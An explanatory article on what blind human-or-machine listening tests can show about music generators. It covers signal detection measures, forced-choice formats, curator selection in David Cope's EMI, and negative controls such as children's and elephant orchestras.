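# What blind human-or-machine listening tests can and cannot show about machine capability

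## How a blind human-or-machine listening test works

In a blind human-or-machine listening test, people hear music without being told its source and say whether a human or a machine made it. Researchers often call this a musical Turing test, after the conversation test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. It is a type of indistinguishability test, in which the machine succeeds if people cannot tell its work from a human's. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) report in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* that it remains one of the most common ways to judge a music generator. If listeners cannot tell the two kinds of music apart, the usual inference is that the machine is "at least as good" as a human. Lerch and colleagues think this follows only under conditions that small, improvised experiments may not meet.

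### One trial

Chang and Jing (2026) used a fairly ordinary procedure in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*. A music student, wearing headphones or sitting in a quiet room, hears 18 melodies of 20 to 30 seconds each in random order. After each melody, the student says whether a human composed it, an AI generated it, or the two collaborated. The student then rates their confidence from 1 to 7 and agrees or disagrees with eight statements, such as "I like this piece of music". In these tests, the student is called a listener and each melody an item.

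An answer is correct if it matches how the item was made. A composer wrote six of the melodies alone. A small generator trained on the composer's own songs produced another six, which were left unchanged, and six more that the composer revised. A human melody that sounds mechanical still counts as human, so a listener can have good musical reasons for a wrong answer.

The 71 students whose answers counted identified the human melodies correctly 45.3% of the time. In their abstract, Chang and Jing report the other 54.7%, saying that listeners misattributed "the majority" of the human melodies. A person guessing among the three answers would misattribute 66.7%. Over all 1,278 answers, 482 (37.7%) were right, slightly more than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and most of the difference came from the human melodies.

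### Formats and their chance levels

The chance level is the average score that guessing would produce. It depends on the answer choices and the scoring rule, so the same percentage can be good in one format and poor in another.

In the yes/no format, a listener hears one item and says whether a machine made it. Chance is 50% when half the items are machine-made. With another mix, someone who always answers "machine" scores the percentage of items that are machine-made. For example, in a test for *M6*, a collection of human and machine music for developing detection software, fifty people each judged ten pieces, five human and five machine-made, without knowing the proportion. They were right 50.4% of the time.

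In a forced-choice test, the listener hears two or more items together and must pick one, for instance the one a machine made. Chance is 1/*m* with *m* items, so with two it is again 50%. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) describes a test built on pairs, each with one human song and one AI song. Writers on music also use "forced choice" for any question with a fixed list of answers, as Chang and Jing do for their three-answer question. In psychophysics, the science of measuring perception, the term covers only tests in which the listener compares items and cannot answer "both", "neither" or "unsure".

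Allowing listeners to answer "unsure" involves a trade-off. *TRIG* (2026), which concerns generated images, notes that a tie option gives more faithful data when two things are indistinguishable, but removes those trials from the decisive count. The effect on the headline result can be large. Suppose 100 people answer, of whom 40 are right, 20 are wrong and 40 are unsure. The share of correct answers is 40% among all respondents, or 67% among those who gave a definite answer. It would be about 60% if the unsure respondents had had to guess. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can spot AI teammates, reported "Not sure" answers separately and counted them as neither "AI" nor "Human".

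Some experimenters score several items together, so that a listener succeeds only by getting all of them right. Someone who labels each item by a coin toss gets two right 25% of the time and three right 12.5% of the time. Even a listener who is right about 70% of single songs gets three in a row only 34% of the time, and would probably fail.

The chance score also depends on what listeners know about the mix. If they know that a pair holds one human and one machine song, a guess gets both labels right half the time, not a quarter. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, gave listeners such pairs in September 2024, using machine songs from the commercial generator Suno. On a calm pair 13.7% labelled the songs correctly, and on an upbeat pair 56.9% did; the percentages fit 7 and 29 people out of 51.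 The score on the calm pair is far below chance because most listeners heard a difference between the songs but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and 80.4% called the human song AI. A score near 50% would have meant that the sound gave the group no shared cue in either direction.

Listeners can also rate the quality of music without being asked whether a human or a machine made it. *A Comprehensive Survey for Evaluation Methodologies of AI-Generated Music* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats such ratings as the main alternative to the musical Turing test. Listeners may score melody or creativity on a five- or seven-point scale. Audio engineers have stricter procedures, such as MUSHRA, in which people rate several versions of a sound against a reference, with an unmarked copy of the reference among them. A rating has no correct answer and therefore no chance level. Different ratings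 of the same music can also disagree. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's participants leaned slightly towards the AI songs when asked which they preferred (51.2% against 43.1%), but 58.9% found the human songs better at conveying the intended emotion, compared with 33.9% for the AI songs.

### Hits, false alarms and response bias

In the yes/no format, the percentage of correct answers depends on both how well the listener hears the difference and how ready the listener is to say "machine". Signal detection theory separates the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account, which also applies to music.

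Each item gives the listener an impression of how machine-like it sounds. Machine items sound more machine-like on average, but impressions vary and the two ranges overlap. The listener sets a threshold, called the criterion, and answers "machine" whenever the impression exceeds it. Calling a machine item "machine" is a hit, and calling a human item "machine" is a false alarm. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms, so a listener can get more hits and fewer false alarms only by hearing the difference better.

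Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of standard deviation:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70%, −0.52 for 30% and −1.28 for 10%. A d′ of 0 means the listener cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. Response bias is a tendency to give one answer regardless of what is playing. One measure of it, c, is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. When machine items are the signal, a positive c means the listener tends to answer "human".

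Suppose one listener flags 70% of machine items and 30% of human ones. Their d′ is 0.52 + 0.52, or about 1.05, and their c is 0. A second listener, more reluctant to call anything machine-made, flags 40% of machine items and 10% of human ones. Their d′ is −0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.03, and their c is about 0.77. The two hear the difference almost equally well, but the fooled rate, the share of machine items a listener calls human, is 30% for the first and 60% for the second. A headline that "machine music fooled listeners 60% of the time" would be true of the second listener, but that listener also called 90% of the human music human.

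The fooled rate alone is very weak evidence about the machine. A listener who answers "human" to every item has a fooled rate of 100%, even if they can hear the difference. Interpreting the rate also requires knowing the share of human items that the same listeners called human.

Published counts are sometimes detailed enough to calculate d′. In *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox*, 32 people judged eight human excerpts and eight from Jukebox, an early neural music generator from OpenAI. They called 180 of 256 machine excerpts "AI", a hit rate of 70.3%, and 99 of 256 human excerpts "AI", a false-alarm rate of 38.7%. The fooled rate is therefore 29.7% and d′ is about 0.82, with a slight bias towards answering "AI". The 0.82 is a rough figure for the group because it comes from pooled answers, and Stanislaw and Todorov would pool people only if their sensitivity and bias are similar.

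When the two kinds of item are equally frequent, accuracy equals one half plus half the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The 50.4% in *M6* thus implies that the two rates differed by less than one percentage point, and the pooled d′ must have been close to zero unless the bias was extreme. Percentage correct is enough for that conclusion, but it is much less informative when sensitivity is moderate and bias is strong. A listener with a d′ of 1.05 who labels only 1% of human items as machine will catch about 10% of machine items, for an accuracy of 54.5%, which is barely above guessing. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) points out the same problem in research on doctored photographs, where many studies reported the proportion correct although their format left room for bias.

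The choice of which items count as the signal is a convention. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a hit is a human voice that the listener calls human. Swapping the roles leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a reader has to check a study's convention before saying which answer its listeners favored. A perfect score makes d′ infinite or undefined, because z of 100% is infinite, and perfect scores are bound to occur with only five machine pieces per listener, as in *M6*. The most common correction, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, changes only the extreme rates. With *n* items of a kind, 100% becomes (*n* − 0.5)/*n* and 0% becomes 0.5/*n*. Another correction adds 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind, and its advocates use it even when no rate is extreme. A listener with five hits out of five and one false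 alarm out of five gets a d′ of about 2.12 with the first correction (rates of 90% and 20%) and about 2.06 with the second (92% and 25%).

The measure is free of bias only if listeners' impressions of human and machine items both follow a normal curve, with the same spread. Impressions of machine music could plausibly vary more than those of human music, with some excerpts sounding flawless and others plainly broken. Checking for this requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings, because yes/no answers cannot show it.

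### From yes/no to forced choice

The same listener scores higher when comparing two items than when judging one. In forced choice the listener has two impressions and picks the item that sounds more machine-like. On average the machine item leads by d′. The difference between two independent impressions, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of √2. The choice is correct whenever that difference comes out above zero, which gives

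proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The listener with rates of 70% and 30% scores 70% in a balanced yes/no test and about 77% in forced choice. The more reluctant listener, with 40% and 10%, scores 65% in yes/no and also about 77% in forced choice. The one who hardly ever accuses goes from 54.5% to 77%. A criterion plays no part in the comparison, so the reluctance drops out.

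The rule also puts different experiments on one scale. The Jukebox answers, with a d′ of 0.82, correspond to about 72% in forced choice. If we set aside the collaborative melodies and count only the answer "human composition" as a yes, Chang and Jing's students said yes to 45.3% of human melodies and 32.4% of AI melodies, which gives a d′ of about 0.34 and a forced-choice score of about 59%. Both groups showed a weak ability to tell human music from machine music, but they heard quite different material, and the scores can't be used to rank the machines.

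This description is idealised, because listeners often favour the first item or the second. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) re-analysed published data and found such order effects "strong and prevalent". In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney re-examined seventeen experiments to test two common assumptions, that forced choice is unbiased and that it brings the √2 gain. Careful experimenters randomise the order and may add pairs with no right answer. The image study *TRIG* did this with two separate sets of real photographs, so a strong preference for one set would have revealed unreliable or biased judging. A music test could do the same with pairs of human songs.

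### What a result may be asked to support

Suppose the format was sound and listeners still did no better than chance. People then use the result to support claims of very different size:

1. These listeners failed on these items.
2. Listeners in general fail on this system's output.
3. The system has a musical capability.
4. The system can deceive.

Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not supply.

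A test can support the claim that its listeners could not tell its human and machine items apart only if it uses the right chance level, a measure that response bias cannot distort, and enough answers to rule out any difference large enough to matter. A non-significant result alone does not rule out such a difference.

General conclusions about listeners and a system's output require a representative sample of both. Lerch and colleagues point out that a lay listener may not know what distinguishes a Bach chorale from other classical music, so failing to tell human from machine may reflect the listener's inexperience. Representative items are even harder to obtain. Pachet and Roy (2015), in *(Manufac) Turing Tests for Music*, argue that a convincing test needs a large number of a system's productions, because a system might be able to make only small variations on a single tune. They also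 recognize that such tests are rare because listening takes as long as the music lasts, and a hundred three-minute songs take five hours. In Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's test, 13.7% of answers were correct on one pair and 56.9% on the other, which suggests how much a result can depend on the choice of item. Chang and Jing acknowledge a related problem in their analysis of the aesthetic ratings. A statistical model that ignores the repeated use of the same 18 melodies overstates how much information the data contain, so they ran a second model as a check.

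A blind listening test collects data about listeners, so the machine's musical capability has to be inferred. *Echoes of Humanity* names the listener, "not a model or algorithm", as its object of study. The inference is difficult because listeners respond to everything in an excerpt at once. Pachet and Roy note that a fantastic melody may do badly because of a poor rendering, and a poor melody may do well because of a good one. In the Jukebox study, artefacts in the audio files may have given away some of the machine excerpts, which would make the hit rate partly a measure of sound quality. Success also does not carry over from one genre to another. A bossa nova guitar accompaniment depends on chord substitution and subtle timing, while an hour of lounge music depends on slow development, and Pachet and Roy knew of no evidence that generating the two has anything in common.

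The meaning of the result also depends on the music used for comparison. Lerch and colleagues imagine a model trained on students' work. If listeners cannot tell its pieces from the students' pieces, both may be amateurish. In their view, such a test can support a claim that the music conforms to the baseline of a particular style, but no claim about its aesthetic or creative worth. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meeting 24, Discussion*, notes for a 2010 course on algorithmic music, raises the further question of whether this kind of test tests the machine at all.

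Pachet and Roy's own proposals are more demanding. In one, jazz musicians improvise together without seeing each other and afterwards say which of their partners was a machine. They may set traps, such as a sudden break or a switch to double time. A machine that passed this test would show that it can respond to other players, which no recorded excerpt can show.

Deception requires yet another kind of evidence, because listeners can form a false belief without anyone or anything trying to cause it. In Chang and Jing's experiment, the generator only produced notes. The researchers withheld the origin of the melodies and told the students everything afterwards. Showing that a system deceives would require evidence that it acts in order to make people believe something false, for example by concealing its origin when someone asks. A person can also use the system's output to deceive. The listening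 test gives some evidence about that risk, but it is imperfect because the question itself tells listeners that a machine may be involved. Someone who hears a song on a streaming service usually has no such warning, and may be easier to mislead than the test suggests.

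## David Cope's Bach imitations and the choice of what the audience hears

In 1981 David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had a commission for an opera and could not write it. He began writing a program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), to compose in his own style. As Cope explained in *Facing the Music* (1999), he knew his own music too intimately to define its style, so he turned to classical composers. By 1999 he counted more than 6,000 works that would not have existed without EMI. Writers on computer music have often cited EMI as a machine that passes a musical Turing test.

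### How EMI composed

Cope first gave the computer rules of harmony. After a year, according to Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer*, it wrote chorales (four-part hymns) at the level of a second-year college student who gets Cs. The version that worked took its material from existing scores. In *Sounds Like Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter summarized the method as "chop up; reassemble".

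*David Cope and Experiments in Musical Intelligence* (da Silva, 2003) explains how the program works. The user supplies a database of works in a similar style, with five numbers for each note: its starting time, pitch, duration, voice and loudness. All the works must be in the same key. The program then searches for what Cope called signatures, short patterns that recur in more than one work by the same composer. Composers vary these patterns, so the matching has to tolerate small differences, and the user sets how much variation to allow.

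The program also labels each group of notes as a statement, preparation, extension, antecedent or consequent. The label depends on how tense the intervals are, where the notes fall in the bar and how long they last. Rules limit the order of the labels. For instance, a consequent can only come somewhere after an antecedent. The program applies the same labels to phrases and whole sections, which gives the new piece some large-scale structure.

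EMI builds a piece by joining fragments that are often only one beat long, keeping the signatures whole. Hutson (2003) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity* that if a beat in one chorale originally led to a D in the top voice, the program may follow it with a fragment of another chorale that starts on D, preferably one whose lower voices fit too. Each small step therefore appears somewhere in Bach's music, although the sequence as a whole is new.

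### What Cope did himself

Cope chose the music for the early databases and typed it in by hand, including 371 Bach chorales. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Cope* (2017), he called Bach the composer best suited to EMI because hundreds of chorales share one style, and Beethoven difficult because each sonata differs so much from the next. Da Silva adds that the user first had to remove trills and other ornaments from the scores, because they confused the search for signatures, and then put them back into the finished piece by hand.

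Cope also chose which pieces audiences would hear. He told the museum that most of the versions of EMI he coded had failed, and that he left out pieces that failed. He usually rejected output that resembled a known work too closely, but he kept some in an opera in the style of Mahler because Mahler liked to quote his own music.

Unselected output sounded less impressive, at least to Cope. For Engadget's *Switched on Bach* (2013), he had EMI write three chorales in front of a reporter and graded them C+, C+ and B. The first placed its cadences too far apart and ended with the wrong note on top. Three chorales are too few to estimate an average, but they are a rare example of EMI's output before anyone had selected from it.

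### The votes

The most famous test of EMI took place at the University of Oregon in October 1997, with Hofstadter presiding. Steve Larson, who taught music theory there, wrote a two-part invention, a short keyboard piece for two voices, in the style of Bach. His wife, the pianist Winifred Kerner, played it along with an invention by EMI and a piece by Bach, and the audience judged which was which. The audience concluded that the computer had written Larson's piece and that Bach had written EMI's. George Johnson covered the contest for the New York Times, and a mailing list later carried his article as *Silicon Bach* (1998).

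The person who posted the article added that listeners took the real Bach for the computer's work. Johnson did not report this. If listeners could use each name only once, they must have credited the real Bach to Larson.

Johnson gave the verdicts without vote counts, and with three possible answers, a piece can be voted "Bach" by little more than a third of the audience. Someone who matches three names to three pieces at random gets all of them wrong one time in three, so a single collective verdict of this kind would not be surprising even if everyone had guessed. The test also included only one invention by EMI.

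About 2,000 people took part in a test at the 1992 conference of the AAAI, the American association for artificial intelligence research. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Cope claimed "absolutely no scientific value" for the test but thought it showed that machine-composed music has "some stylistic validity". His caution was justified, because 2,000 answers in a yes/no vote give a percentage accurate to within about two points, but only for the pieces played. A larger audience would not show how listeners would judge the pieces they did not hear.

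Hofstadter ran a similar vote in nearly all his lectures on EMI. He played a handful of two-voice pieces and told the audience that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI. Usually about two-thirds of the audience identified the Bach correctly. If they had been choosing between one Bach piece and one EMI piece, that would correspond to a d′ of about 0.61, a modest but real ability to hear the difference. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty mistook an EMI mazurka for Chopin and the Chopin for EMI. Their answers were far too lopsided to be guesses, so they must have heard a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion about which piece was Chopin's.

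People most often retell the Oregon and Eastman tests, but most of the audience usually answered correctly. The tests people hear about were therefore selected, as were the pieces the audiences heard.

Cope played the same guessing game with his own audiences. Hutson reports that most nonmusicians were right about half the time and most musicians only slightly more often, but that nobody had studied this formally. Hutson tried the game with two composers at MIT, Peter Child and John Harbison, using a CD on which Cope had put two human and two EMI pieces in each of three groups. Both struggled with the Bach. Harbison had no trouble with the Chopin. He heard authentic fragments in one of the imitations but thought they "didn't string together very well".

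### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose 5% of a program's outputs would pass a listening test. One output picked at random then has a 5% chance. The chance that all of *n* outputs fail is 0.95^*n*, if each passes or fails independently, so the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95^*n*

If each output of a program independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 60 passes is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. A curator who can recognise a passing output will therefore do as well in public as someone who takes the first output of a program that passes 95% of the time, and the audience cannot tell the two programs apart.

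Sixty is a small number for EMI, which once produced 5,000 chorales while Cope was out getting a sandwich. Even if only one in a thousand of its pieces could pass, a batch of 5,000 would contain at least one that did 99% of the time. Someone would still have to find it, and at a minute each, 5,000 chorales take 83 hours to hear.

Real curators also make mistakes. A curator might, for example, keep 80% of the pieces that would pass and 10% of those that would not. Sixty outputs contain on average three good pieces, of which the curator keeps 2.4, and 57 bad ones, of which the curator keeps 5.7. About 30% of the chosen pieces would then pass, compared with 5% of all outputs. The curator's selection has raised the program's apparent pass rate sixfold without any change to the program.

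A selected sample is therefore evidence of the best that the program and the curator can do together. That is the right thing to measure for a composer who wants usable material from EMI and may not care about the failures. Someone who wants to know what EMI typically produces on its own needs a random sample. Cope made this possible by putting all 5,000 chorales online. If listeners rejected all 60 chorales in a random sample, the same arithmetic would suggest a pass rate below 5%. A later test came closer to random sampling by using Suno songs that the researchers had not chosen themselves.

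Selection cannot fully explain Cope's results, though. A seven-note scale allows about 6 × 10^33 different 40-note melodies, far too many for a curator to find a Bach chorale by listening through them. For Cope to find good pieces among thousands, the program must already have excluded nearly everything that does not sound like Bach.

### Who gets the credit

That narrowing came from Cope's rules and Bach's scores, so it is hard to say who deserves the credit when a piece passes the test. Smoliar (1994), in *Computers Compose Music, But Do We Listen?*, compares EMI to a musical dice game attributed to Mozart, in which players roll dice to choose each bar of a dance from a table. The bars fit together because Mozart wrote them to be interchangeable, so Smoliar regards Mozart as the composer and the player as someone rolling dice. By the same reasoning, Cope composed EMI's music when he designed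 the system that assembles it.

Cope agreed, arguing that the dead composers had not written these pieces and that EMI did nothing unless a human programmed and started it, so "by process of elimination" he was the composer. He told Pacific Standard that computers were "wonderfully organized shovels" and that nobody credits the shovel for the hole.

The shovel comparison seems to understate EMI's role, since the program ordered the notes in ways Cope did not foresee. When it produced its first successful Mozart movement, he half believed he was hearing a real sonata. But he also thought that the person using the program mattered. He told The Independent that it would "horrify" him to hear someone else's EMI Mozart symphony and find it as good as his own. To test whether the user matters, several people could work with the same program and scores, and the same listeners could hear the pieces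 they chose along with a random draw from the program's output. If the random pieces did nearly as well as the chosen ones, the curator would deserve little of the credit for passing.

One can also argue that selection is part of composing. Human composers discard drafts, and nobody thinks less of their work for it. Hutson notes that on some accounts of creativity, producing thousands of ideas is not enough without separating the good from the bad. On that view, EMI did only part of the composing, and a trained composer did the rest. Decades later, a project to complete Beethoven's Tenth Symphony with AI divided the work in the same way. Scientific American describes the composer Walter Werzowa choosing the best of the machine's continuations each morning.

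### When a person plays the machine's score

EMI produced scores, so a person or a machine had to play them. In Oregon the same pianist played all three pieces on the same instrument. This removed clues in the sound, such as the audio artefacts that may have revealed that some of Jukebox's excerpts were machine-made, and left the audience to judge the composition.

The pianist's performance also added human expression. Smoliar argues that audiences listen to performances rather than compositions, much as a skilled actor can make a telephone directory sound like literature. A good pianist plays all the pieces expressively, so this does not automatically favour the machine. But it may hide the machine's particular weakness if the pianist makes an aimless passage sound purposeful. Kerner presumably also knew which piece was her husband's. A stricter test would use a performer who did not know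 who or what had composed each piece.

Cope tried the opposite approach on EMI's first album, *Bach by Design*. He had a Disklavier, a modern player piano, perform the music so that people would hear exactly what the program had composed. Reviewers complained about the stiff playing. Cope felt he could not win, because critics thought EMI's work sounded mechanical when a machine played it and credited the musicians when people played it well.

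An experiment with that album shows how much the playing can matter. In *Эксперименты над стереотипами?* ("Experiments on stereotypes?"), Pesenka (2025) asked 63 postgraduate trainees at the Moscow Conservatory to listen to two pieces from it. They could answer that both were by Bach, both by EMI, or one by each, in either order. Both were by EMI, and 55.6% of the trainees said so, where guessing would give 25%. Another 41.2% thought one piece was by Bach, and 3.2% thought both were. Pesenka stresses how much doubt this leaves, but across the two pieces the trainees attributed EMI's music to Bach in only about 30 of 126 judgements, a fooled rate of 24%.

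Part of that success may have come from the piano. One trainee wrote that the "electronic" sound suggested computer music from the first seconds, and that it took time to set this prejudice aside. Others thought EMI would have had a better chance with a live performer. Pesenka played no real Bach on the Disklavier, so nobody knows how often the trainees would have attributed it to EMI too. The trainees also gave musical reasons, and four independently said the music seemed to tread water.

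### What Hofstadter and Cope thought EMI showed

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that a program would have to live in the world, and know joy and loneliness, before it could write music like that of the great composers. In 1995 he came across an EMI mazurka in a book by Cope and played it on his piano. It had small flaws, but it sounded like Chopin and seemed to express something, which left him "truly shaken".

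Hofstadter's worry does not depend on any audience vote. He had always believed that music that moved him was a direct message from another person's inner life. EMI had no inner life, and its workings were thousands if not millions of times simpler than a brain. If it could produce piece after piece that moved him as Chopin's music did, he could no longer infer from the music that Chopin had felt anything deeply. Perhaps Chopin, music or the human mind was shallower than he had thought. His report is more credible because he knew a computer had written the mazurka, which should have made him harder to move.

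The argument depends on "piece after piece", which a selected repertoire cannot establish. The process also involved human feeling, because Cope listened to the pieces and chose among them.

Cope thought that all composers recombine music they have heard, and that their skill lies in how large a fragment they take and how elegantly they join it to others. He saw EMI as a working demonstration of this. When Pacific Standard asked how he knew that people compose this way, he replied that he could not see where else their music would come from. His answer is weak because two different processes can give similar results. His claim about style is stronger. If many listeners hear Bach in music assembled from signatures and a simple grammar of tension, those ingredients must account for much of what people recognise as Bach, even if Cope picked the best examples.

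Cope told Johnson that real Bach was still better than EMI's imitations, and that EMI's music was beautiful but "maybe not profound". EMI alarmed Hofstadter, but he also heard its limits. Three seconds of it sounded like Bach to him, but after twenty or thirty it was like listening to random lines from a Keats sonnet.

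## Elephants and untrained children who passed as composers

Hofstadter had assumed that moving music comes from somebody with something to express. The composer Dave Soldier, who is also the Columbia University neuroscientist David Sulzer, tested a similar assumption without using a machine. In his 2002 paper "Eine Kleine Naughtmusik", he argued that genuine music requires a composer with intent. He used "Naughtmusik" to mean sounds that resemble music but are made by players without that intent, and he wanted to know whether people could tell it from genuine music.

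### Eight trials

The Tangerine Awkestra was a group of children aged two to nine who listened to free jazz by Ornette Coleman and others, then recorded in a studio on instruments they did not know how to play. Soldier asked five musically sophisticated adults to tell the children's recordings from avant-garde music. The adults were right in five of eight trials, a result the MIT OpenCourseWare course notes call "not iron-clad".

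If each trial had two equally likely answers, someone guessing would get five or more right with probability

(56 + 28 + 8 + 1)/256 = 93/256

or about 36%. The adults therefore gave no real evidence that they could hear the difference. They gave no real evidence that they couldn't, either, because a listener who is right 75% of the time would score five or fewer about 32% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the adults' true accuracy runs from roughly 24% to 92%. Only a score of seven or eight would have been statistically significant, and the 75% listener would reach that in little more than a third of attempts. Nor does the total show how often the children passed as professionals, since an adult could also err by taking professionals for children.

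Soldier also wrote about the Thai Elephant Orchestra, but the elephants seem to have had no part in these eight trials. He founded the orchestra in 2000 with the conservationist Richard Lair, at an elephant conservation centre in Lampang. Soldier's *Thai Elephant Orchestra* describes up to 16 elephants playing giant instruments, most of them steel. The magazine White Fungus quotes his 2002 paper, in which he asked people who did not know who was playing whether the sounds were music. They all replied, "Of course it's music."

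The listeners were unanimous, but Soldier had asked them only whether they were hearing music. If music is defined by how something sounds, they were right. Someone who calls any organised sound music would have given the same answer.

### What a negative control adds

In laboratory work, a negative control is a sample known to lack whatever the test is meant to find. If it tests positive anyway, a positive result on a real sample means little. Untrained children and elephants can serve as negative controls in a listening test. If listeners mistake their music for composers' work, then passing the test does not show that a machine can compose.

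The strength of a pass as evidence depends on a ratio:

P(pass, given the capability) / P(pass, given no capability)

Suppose 90% of systems with the capability pass a listening test, and 10% of those without it. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system has the capability by nine. If instead 80% of the systems without it pass, the odds rise by only an eighth. Most listening tests include no source that lacks the capability, so their results give no estimate of how often such sources pass. Soldier's experiment at least tried to measure this, but eight trials were far too few.

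It is also debatable whether his players lacked what he said they lacked. *The Aliens Get Nuclear Bugs In Them And Pop* (2006), a MetaFilter forum discussion, quotes an account of how the children's group began. Their teacher, Katie Down, played them records by Coleman and Roscoe Mitchell. The children said they could do that, and she said they could not and brought her instruments to school. Children who set out to prove that they can play free jazz clearly intend something. Their lack of training makes them a good control for claims of instrumental skill, but they are a poor control for claims of artistic intent.

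Soldier and Lair built the elephants' instruments, many of them modelled on those of local musical traditions, so people had chosen the available notes in advance. As with Cope and EMI, part of the credit belongs to the people who narrowed the choices. One elephant, Prathida, may have cared how the music sounded. When Soldier put a "bad note" in the middle of her xylophone, she avoided it until one day she began playing it and would not stop. He wondered whether she had discovered dissonance and liked it, though a single anecdote can't settle that.

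A simple program would make a cleaner control. Pachet and Roy point out that imitative music is extremely easy to generate with a first-order Markov chain, a program that picks each note at random, weighted by how often that note follows the previous one in existing scores. Such a program does not plan phrases or whole pieces. If its output passed as human work as often as an elaborate system's did, with the same listeners and the same sound, the elaborate system's success would be no evidence of musical planning.

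The result also depends on what the children's music is compared with. Listeners would presumably have had no trouble telling it from recordings of Bach, but free jazz allows so much that they have fewer grounds for ruling a recording out. One jazz listener on MetaFilter, who knew that children were playing, kept waiting for the tension to resolve, as it would with professionals, and compared the effect to "a joke with no punchline". A short excerpt would have hidden this lack of resolution.

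### Paintings by children and chimpanzees

A negative control can also fail to pass, which strengthens the test. Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner, psychologists at Boston College, examined the old complaint that a child could have painted an abstract masterpiece. Hawley-Dolan told The Psychologist's *Big Picture* (2011) that nobody confuses children's stories with literature. Either people really could not tell abstract art from the marks of the unskilled, or the confusion was "more apparent than real".

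*Seeing the Mind Behind the Art* (2011) reports an experiment in which students saw pairs of similar-looking paintings, one by an abstract expressionist and one by a child or an animal. The students said which they liked more and which they thought was better. The first pairs had no labels, while later ones had labels such as "artist" or "child", some correct and some reversed. The students favoured the professional paintings on both questions, even when the labels were reversed.

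The margin was small. *What's behind abstract art* (2011), a blog post about the study, reports that the 40 psychology undergraduates preferred the professional's painting 56% of the time, and the 32 art undergraduates 62% of the time. Since the psychology students chose the child's or animal's work 44% of the time, an experimenter who showed one pair to one student could easily have seen the professional lose. If the true rate is 56%, an experiment needs about 430 independent choices to have an 80% chance of a significant result. With eight trials, the chance is about 7%. Soldier's result is thus quite compatible with a weak but real ability to hear the difference.

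The study measured preference and judgement of quality, since the students did not have to say who had painted what. Hawley-Dolan and Winner nevertheless concluded that "people see the mind behind the art". The students' reasons offer some support for this, because they saw more signs of intention in the professional works, according to National Geographic's *A child couldn’t paint that*. Winner (2018) later described working with an art historian, Claude Cernuschi, on six qualities, including a sense of intention, that might reveal which works were by professionals. But people can prefer a painting for its colour or balance and mention intention only when asked to explain.

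Even so, the experiment shows what a useful control looks like. If a painting program did as well as the abstract expressionists over several hundred comparisons, while the children and animals again did worse, the program would have done something the children and animals could not. The judges would also have shown that they could notice the difference.

### Turing's interrogator and Ariza's toy tests

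Neither Soldier's adults nor Cope's audiences could question the composer, whereas the test in Turing's 1950 paper consisted entirely of questioning. *All of the Rules of Jazz*, an article on computers that improvise, describes the party game Turing began with. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman to find out which is which. The woman answers truthfully, and the man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and proposed this as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?"

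He left much of the design open, including the number of interrogators and their qualifications, as *Towards Evaluation of Autonomously Generated Musical Compositions* (2022) points out. He did mention a figure of 70% correct identifications after five minutes of questioning, and the MIT notes treat a machine as passing if its interrogators score below that. The Tangerine Awkestra passed by that standard, since Soldier's adults were right 62.5% of the time, although questioning would have exposed a four-year-old at once.

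Christopher Ariza, who taught the MIT course, argued in "The Interrogator as Critic" (2009) that musical versions of the test lose what made Turing's version demanding. He borrowed the word "toy" from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who used it for any test of only a fragment of human ability. Loughran and O'Neill explain Ariza's two versions in *Generative Music Evaluation* (2016). In a musical directive toy test, the interrogator gives a human and a machine the same instruction, perhaps a style or something more abstract, and judges which result is the human's. In a musical output toy test, the interrogator gives no instruction and only hears what the two have produced. Cope's tests were output tests, as are nearly all blind listening tests.

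Letting an interrogator give instructions can expose weaknesses that an output test hides. Suppose a program can handle only 10% of the requests a musician might make. If an interrogator picks five requests at random, the program has one chance in 100,000 of handling them all. In an output test, somebody can play five pieces from the 10% that it does well. Even a program that handles 80% of requests would handle all five only about a third of the time.

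Ariza's other objection, which applies to both versions, is that listeners can't judge music the way an interrogator judges conversation. An interrogator can ask something any adult would know and follow up on an odd answer. Pachet and Roy agree that music has no equivalent of this shared common sense, because people hear it so differently depending on their culture and training. Listeners fall back on taste and on expectations about how computer music sounds, so someone who finds a melody ugly may call it machine-made for that reason alone. Loughran and O'Neill report Ariza's view that more of these tests would reveal "the limits of musical judgement" rather than any innovation in the systems.

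He adds in his course notes that "all executed tests report a win for the computer". One reason could be that such tests are easy to pass. If the experimenter counts any failure to detect the machine as a success for it, a small or noisy test will usually end in success. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave 16 judges a 28-question test on human and computer poetry. They got 48% right, and Kurzweil wrote that computers were entering an era of success in such narrow tests.

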